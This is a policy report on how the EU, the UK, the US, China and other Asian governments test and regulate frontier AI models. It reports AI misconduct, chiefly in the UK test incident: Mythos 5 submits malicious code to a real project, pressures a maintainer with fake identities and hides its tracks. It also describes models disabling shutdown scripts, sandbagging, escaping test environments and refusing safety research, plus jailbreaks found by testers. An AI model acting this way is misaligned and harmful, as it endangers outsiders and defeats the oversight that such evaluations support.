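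The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the first real test of the rules. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. If the incident counts as a serious security breach under the Code, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office within five days. But the break-in happened in July, just before the Commission gained the power to issue fines.

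The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

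The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

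It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, and lawyers were already disputing this in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies can argue that this exemption includes tests that went wrong.

The Commission has two possible answers. The first is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. Stanciuc reports a version of this argument that would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The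 first answer seems stronger, especially for any model that was already on sale in Europe at the time.

The outcome matters well beyond these two companies. If the exemption protects them, the AI Office could examine a dangerous model only after it went on sale, and would have no authority over most accidents inside the companies.

Some campaigners think the Commission is moving too slowly. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The second complaint is more serious. The Commission can wait a while to impose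 a fine, because it has five years to do so and each formal request restarts that period, but it cannot check a company's test results without people who can run the tests.

### The French and German institutes

EU member states can set up their own testing institutes, but only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A national institute must therefore either get the developer's consent, as AISI does, or test models that anyone can download.

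France created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit. INESIA is a network of existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's office for coordinating defence and security steers it jointly with the economy ministry. This structure let France start quickly, because it already had people who could test software, but it leaves INESIA without the independent budget and large dedicated staff that AISI has.

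Germany took longer. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI security institute, after a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's banks. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says the institute will analyse the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute will also review whether German laws are adequate for an AI crisis.

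The institute started work in Berlin at the end of August without ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Days later, Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were still competing with Berlin to host it permanently. Wählisch considers the city much less important than the institute's mandate and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk, which the government had yet to settle.

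*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case for making the institute a limited company owned by the state. Pay is a large part of that case, because German public pay scales are rigid and an institute that must follow them will struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want. Britain has had the same problem, and AISI has succeeded partly because it was allowed to pay technical staff well above normal civil service rates.

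### One model, two launches

Suppose an American company with an annual turnover of €20 billion plans to release a new model in London and Brussels on 1 March 2027. It has signed the Code of Practice and has a voluntary agreement with AISI. On 4 January it learns that training will pass 10²⁵ operations.

| Stage | London | Brussels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 18 January | No legal duty to tell anyone | The company must notify the Commission |
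| Before release | AISI may ask for early access, perhaps with safeguards reduced, on dates the two sides agree | The AI Office should already have the company's safety framework; it can demand information by a date it sets |
| 1 March | The company releases the model when it likes | The company can release without approval, but owes a full or interim model report |
| By 22 March | Nothing further is due | The full report is due if the company sent an interim one |
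| After release | AISI can test the public version and ask for closer access | The Commission can demand access for its own tests, then ask for fixes, restrictions or a recall |

If the company refused to cooperate, Britain's AISI would lose its early access to the model. It could still test the version on sale after 1 March, much as any customer can, and ministers could complain publicly or privately. Refusing would break no law, and the launch would go ahead.

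In the European Union, the consequences depend on what the company refuses to do. If it ignores the duty to notify, or a formal demand for information or access, the Commission can open a case that might end in a fine of up to €600 million. The model would normally stay on sale during the case. To take it off the market quickly, the Commission would need signs of both an urgent danger and a breach of the Act. Missing a deadline that exists only in the Code is less serious in itself, because the Code is voluntary, but the company would have to show that it was meeting its legal duties another way.

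The company can also launch in Britain first and in the EU later. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld from the EU a model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU is a large market, so few companies would stay away for long. But a delay of some months costs a developer much less than a recall. The delay also hinders a government that wants to test new models early, because people elsewhere will be using the model before European officials have any legal power over it.

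## How do China and other Asian governments check models before release?

China has an approval step that Britain and the European Union lack. A company there must pass a security assessment and get its generative AI service onto an official register before the public can use it. The assessment mostly concerns the content of the service's answers, especially on politics. South Korea has a law on models trained with the most computing power but no approval step, while the institutes in Japan, Singapore and India depend on companies' cooperation.

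### China's register

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to register services that are open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This includes almost any popular chatbot. A company that uses a model only for research or for its own staff does not have to register it.

According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company in China that develops a model, fine-tunes one or runs one on its own servers must complete a full "filing". If its app just sends requests to a model that has already completed filing, it needs only a lighter "registration". Local offices manage registration, according to Digital Policy Alert.

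The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides on filings. A company first assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it, then applies through the CAC's provincial office. Officials there review the documents and test the model with their own questions before the application goes to the national office. The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record, but the CAC can send an application back or refuse it, so in practice the company is asking for approval.

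The register held 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). AppInChina put the total at 988 by 30 June 2026, an increase of about 40 a month. By comparison, Britain's AISI covered a little over 30 frontier systems in two years of research. Most of the Chinese services are not frontier models, and officials can't be studying each one in similar depth.

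DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the register, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Every service must display its filing or registration number. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* reports that the CAC can take down a service that has not filed, and that app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it.

### What a service has to score

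*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is the main guide to the assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approved. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

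The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are mainly about politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting separatism, terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter mainly in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

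A company has to build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. The first has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out all 31 risks. The second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer. Assessors then take samples, and the table shows the minimum sample sizes and required scores under the standard.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
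| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 900 acceptable answers in each sample (90%) |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 285 refusals (95%) |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 15 refusals (5%) |
| Training data | Does not apply | 4,000 items checked by people | At least 3,840 clean items (96%) |

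Companies must also use software to check at least a tenth of the training data, and 98% of that sample must be clean. They have to meet all the conditions, so a high score on one test cannot make up for failing another.

A developer could pass the first refusal test by making its model refuse everything that sounds political, but the model would then fail the second, because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way the assessors accept.

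A company also needs some margin for bad luck. If its model refuses exactly 95% of the forbidden questions in the long run, it will pass a 300-question test only a little more than half the time. At 97% it will pass about 98% of the time.

### Content rather than ability

The standard's minimum question counts give priority to the 17 risks in the first two groups, on public order and discrimination. Each of these needs at least 50 questions in the first bank, or 850 in total. The other 14 risks need at least 20 each, or 280 in total, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. The refusal bank has to cover only the same 17 public order and discrimination risks.

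The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to find flaws in software, guide someone through growing a virus or evade human control. A request for bomb-making instructions would probably come under the catch-all item for illegal content, and the standard requires companies to protect their own systems against hackers. But assessors judge the answers a service gives with its safeguards on, not what the model could do without them.

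A 90% pass mark makes sense for this purpose because one offensive answer usually does limited harm. It would be far too low for testing whether a model refuses to help with weapons, because a user could keep asking until the model helped.

China's other rules do little to fill this gap. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government" (quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

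Open-weight models, which include many of the best models from China's leading developers, may avoid the assessment. The standard defines a service as the use of AI to provide content to the public, and publishing weights for download doesn't clearly fit that definition. A Chinese company that later runs the model for the public must file its own service, but a user abroad need not.

### What China has added on frontier dangers

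Chinese officials have paid more attention to these dangers since 2025, but mostly in guidance. In September 2025 TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes as non-binding. The framework warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training. To address loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" that people could use in an emergency. It also discussed the dangers of open-weight models, but proposed little beyond better assessment.

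Guidance of this kind can become binding. Sheehan and Singer note that some standards for labelling AI-generated content, based on the first framework, were in force within about a year. They expect China to turn guidance into rules much faster than the United States does.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, at least in name. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The association is a network of existing universities and laboratories, and it mainly serves as a point of contact for foreign institutes. It cannot make a company submit a model or delay a release.

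In 2026 China added more on testing:

- A new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. It commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and assessment, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, but creates no new binding duties for developers.
- In February a new version of a state-backed safety benchmark added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported. TC260 also set up a standards group, whose chair called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".
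- By July the authorities had begun work on another benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists data leaks and hallucinations among its concerns.

Chinese officials still put political risks first, but Claude Mythos seems to have worried them much as it worried Washington. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in September, beginning with threats to political and ideological security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

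The most detailed Chinese document on these dangers is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September. It discusses AI systems that improve themselves, attack networks without instructions, or deceive testers and hide their true abilities. It also cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, did badly on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real systems. These escapes closely resemble the incidents that American companies disclosed over the summer. The framework calls for AI to remain under human control but names innovation as the "first priority". Like version 2.0, it is guidance and gives officials no new power to stop a release.

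Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference in July, found that regulators focused on content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as a compliance obligation. The September framework partly updates this view, since it makes it hard to say that Chinese officials ignore loss of control. But the binding assessment has not changed, and companies put most of their effort into passing it.

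Another problem is that the people who can test frontier models often lack power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds this problem in both China and the United States. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but it may not have the specialists to measure how well the underlying model can attack a network.

### DeepSeek's own rules

On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks. It covers hacking, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). These are almost exactly the four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice, and the policy also uses the European term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have written it as much for EU regulators as for Chinese ones.

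Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test it in all four areas without the protections of its online service, since anyone who downloads the model won't have them. It then places the model in one of three tiers:

1. L1 models are weaker in the relevant area than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after ordinary safety tests.
2. L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the best closed ones. They need further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal committee.
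3. L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek can publish them only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety, and the committee must approve these too.

This is closer to a test for dangerous ability than anything in the filing standard, and it covers the open-weight releases that the standard seems to miss. But the first tier has no fixed limit. Whenever any company publishes a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release stronger models after only ordinary tests. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and teams, with outside experts only when needed. No Chinese authority appears to check its decisions.

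### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it covers many uses of AI and places extra safety duties on the systems trained with the most computation. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in Biden's order. The extra duties apply only if a system also meets conditions on how advanced and risky it is.

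Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they have met these duties. Companies don't need approval before launch, but the ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct it. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

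Officials said in January that no Korean system yet met the law's conditions. DeepSeek's V3 used only about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold, so an efficient developer could easily build a capable model that stays below it. The European Commission can designate a capable model even if it falls below the EU's threshold, but the Korean law has no obvious equivalent.

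The Korean law's penalties are also tiny compared with the EU's. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would probably comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state research laboratory. The act gives the institute a legal basis, which the British and American institutes lack, but the institute does not decide whether models can be released.

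### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes the technology. Under it, the government can investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law contains no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on evaluation methods. The agreement could lead to early access to models, though neither side announced any.

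Singapore has no general AI law, and its institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. The institute concentrates on how models behave in Asian languages and cultures, which American and British testers can easily neglect. In late 2024 the government had people from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Companies had already released all four, so this was not pre-deployment testing.

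India announced its institute in January 2025. It is a network of universities and other partners that works on problems such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, and it has no power over companies. In late 2025 the government said India did not need a separate AI law for now.

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law because its Gemini chatbot had given an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks after announcing it.

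None of these three institutes seems to have publicly reported testing a foreign company's model before release. No law requires developers to give them access, and an American developer that already works with CAISI and AISI may see little reason to add another round of tests. The best argument for another round is probably that a safeguard may work in English but fail in Tamil or Japanese.

### Does China show where approval leads?

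Critics of American vetting, including Loesel, cite China as a warning that a government with the power to check models can end up controlling their output.

China's system started as content control rather than as a test for dangerous abilities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had been censoring the internet for years before the interim measures of 2023 required AI-generated content to uphold "socialist core values". Officials are only now adding guidance on hacking, weapons and loss of control.

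Passing one of the two kinds of test reveals little about how a model would do on the other. A model's opinions about the government don't affect its score on a hacking task. Z.ai's chatbot was among the first that China approved in 2023, yet the company's GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks in CAISI's tests.

But this answers only part of the objection. The Indian case suggests that a democratic government can also be tempted to demand prior permission when a chatbot offends its leader. American officials also mixed the two kinds of test when they told CAISI, in Trump's AI Action Plan, to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Some tests fall between the two. Measuring harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code covers, requires deciding which kinds of persuasion are harmful.

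China is therefore weak evidence that testing models for hacking ability leads to censorship. Its example more strongly suggests that censorship can follow when one office has strong views about the content of products and the power to keep them off the market. A government that wanted to test for dangerous abilities could reduce the risk of censorship by fixing the list of dangers in law and letting companies appeal to a court.

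The United States could also publish its pass marks, as China does. American developers cannot look up the threshold that the NSA sets, while Chinese companies can look up how many answers their models must get right, even though the CAC keeps its own questions secret and its political limits are often vague.

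## What has government testing changed, and what can it miss?

Government testers have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of leading models, and the companies have changed those safeguards in response. OpenAI and Anthropic first described such fixes in detail in September 2025. The table lists the cases with the clearest public accounts. In each case, the information about the fix comes from the company itself.

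| Product | What the testers found | What the company says it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate its user | OpenAI repaired them within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | AISI sent more than a dozen reports on ways around the biological safeguards | OpenAI changed its software, retrained filters and tightened enforcement |
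| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | CAISI and AISI got past the filters, for instance with coded text or false claims that a person had already reviewed the exchange | Anthropic closed the gaps and redesigned part of its safeguards |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests | OpenAI updated its safeguards |

ChatGPT Agent operates a web browser for its user. CAISI's testers at first thought that the product's other defences made the two flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the version OpenAI had already released, so this case is stronger evidence for continued testing after release than for testing before it.

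AISI's testing led OpenAI to change GPT-5.5, but nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that the change was enough. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request of a given kind. OpenAI said its own red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified, but AISI could not properly test that version.

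Finding the jailbreak took only six hours, which also raises doubts about OpenAI's own testing. The company had strong reason to find it first and had presumably spent much longer looking.

In 2026, AI companies have given Britain's AISI most of the published credit for government testing. Transformer reported that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies kept private, especially in classified tests, but most of the public evidence of its effect on American models is more than a year old.

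None of these accounts describes a company cancelling or postponing a launch because of what a government tester found.

### Delays without published reasons

Two American launches ran into trouble with officials in June 2026, when export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6. Neither should be counted as a result of testing. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle between people with access to Trump, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

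A worrying test result may still have started the argument. The government has published neither a result nor its reason for acting, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped a dangerous model or interfered with a safe one.

### Too little time

Evaluators have long complained about having too little time with models. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. AISI had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra more than a year later.

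A developer can save time by giving testers an unfinished version. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. This works fairly well for measuring ability, which probably changes little in the last weeks before a launch, but badly for testing safeguards, because developers can keep adjusting them until release day. That is why AISI could not check the final GPT-5.5. Testers can also use their time better with a tool AISI has published, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where the result is still uncertain.

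### Too little money, at least in Washington

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that all the work CAISI was given in Trump's AI Action Plan and Howard Lutnick's 2025 announcement would cost up to $84 million a year. CAISI has $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

The largest part of the estimate is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and following the field would cost another $13.7 million. IFP also priced a minimal CAISI at $26 million, enough for basic tests of new American and foreign models but not for many of its other duties. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, a request it prepared before Mythos Preview came out.

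The $84 million figure includes work that has little to do with examining models, such as representing the United States in international standards bodies. The $26 million figure is therefore probably a better guide to what CAISI needs to keep up with new releases.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Much of the reason is the need for secure computing. Some tests require the model's weights, and an agency that holds a frontier model's weights becomes a target for foreign spies.

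The best reply to the complaint that CAISI has too little money is that the government could find more without waiting for Congress. IFP notes that managers can reallocate roughly 70% of NIST's main laboratory account of about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, though other laboratories would then have less.

Staff may be harder to find than money. IFP's estimate assumes technical salaries of about $195,000, far below what frontier companies pay. Politics has also made staffing harder. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns in April, four days after he took over CAISI, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Private evaluators have fewer such problems. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million raised in six months, nearly five times CAISI's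 annual budget.

### Models in use before launch, and models nobody can recall

A test timed to a public launch comes too late if the model does damage inside the company first. METR made this argument in January 2025, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supported it, because the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. Companies also use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers.

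UK AISI has started to simulate the use of models as research assistants inside an AI company. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no confirmed sabotage in the four models the institute tested, though two of them often refused to help with safety research. The institute also attacks the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their own models.

Evaluators can also assess a company on a regular schedule instead of waiting for a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Neither the American nor the British government has a legal right to similar access.

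If a tester finds a danger in an open-weight model after publication, no one can get the copies back. Testing the best closed models gives some warning of what people will soon be able to download, but that warning is getting shorter. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. At that pace, an open-weight model with the hacking ability of April's Mythos Preview would be available sometime between August and November.

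Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Testing before the weights go online is still the strongest protection, but in most countries it depends on the developer's agreement.

### The British test that reached real people

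In July 2026 a government test itself endangered the public. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the models open internet access so they could download tools, as was then its normal practice.

Between 25 and 28 July, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the fullest account.

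In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing software. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

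One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

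AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when data began leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

On 21 July the AI Security Institute described an earlier warning sign, a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and had set off a security alert. Impossible tasks also contributed to the later incident. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But in others it had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders.

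AISI correctly stressed that its test conditions differed from those of models on public sale. This is less reassuring than it sounds because Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety filters built into Fable 5, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

### Did the model know?

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this belief mattered by rerunning the episode for AISI in a simulation with no internet connection. The researchers started just before the malicious submission and added facts to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These facts showed that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. The researchers then let the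 model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model adopts whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

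Other models had the same fault to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

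Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI. The assessment confirms the nine runs and calls the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty. The two organisations shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. AISI has given the transcripts to METR for a separate review.

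AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most testing around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now restricts internet access, monitors tests as they run and has changed how it designs them. The pause also had a drawback, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it.

AISI learned about this behaviour before a more capable model showed it somewhere with weaker defences. That is a good reason to continue testing, but it doesn't justify testing on the open internet, because the maintainer had not agreed to take part and the later simulations produced the same behaviour without involving outsiders.

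### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test. Testers also have to worry about models that behave well only because they suspect they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Good results are hard to trust when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the rerun of the July incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to draw conclusions.

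Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

AISI's best answer is to give bad results more weight than good ones when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model attacks someone while saying that the person is simulated, the attack is still worrying, because the July incident showed that a model can be wrong about this. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, so testers need to compare it with records of the model's ordinary use, which normally only the developer has.

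### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to see such records is to place outside evaluators inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic linked the arrangement to its pledge under the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

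In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope.

This access is much closer than what CAISI had when it sent prompts to American models through a cloud interface. Evaluators inside a company can study a model before the company schedules its launch and examine the controls around it. METR staff have already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with a colleague from another research group, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

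On paper, the evaluators who test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have more freedom to publish than CAISI, which officials told to stop publishing. METR publishes its own conclusions about Anthropic, which can require redactions but can't veto a report. OpenAI's evaluators also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result from inside the company, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

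Independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

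Those ties matter, but using a government tester does not necessarily solve the problem. AISI also needs the companies' consent for access, and CAISI has had trouble staying independent of the White House. METR can at least publish an unwelcome conclusion without a minister's approval.

For the American hacking benchmark, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that research centres already under contract to the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Pentagon, which also oversees the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

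## Do Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree on testing?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have jointly sponsored several bills to write frontier model testing into law, and few members who work on the subject oppose testing itself. They disagree about whether companies must take part, when the government may stop a release, and whether states may keep their own rules. No frontier testing bill had become law by early December 2026, so the American programmes still depended on voluntary agreements and on an executive order that any president can withdraw.

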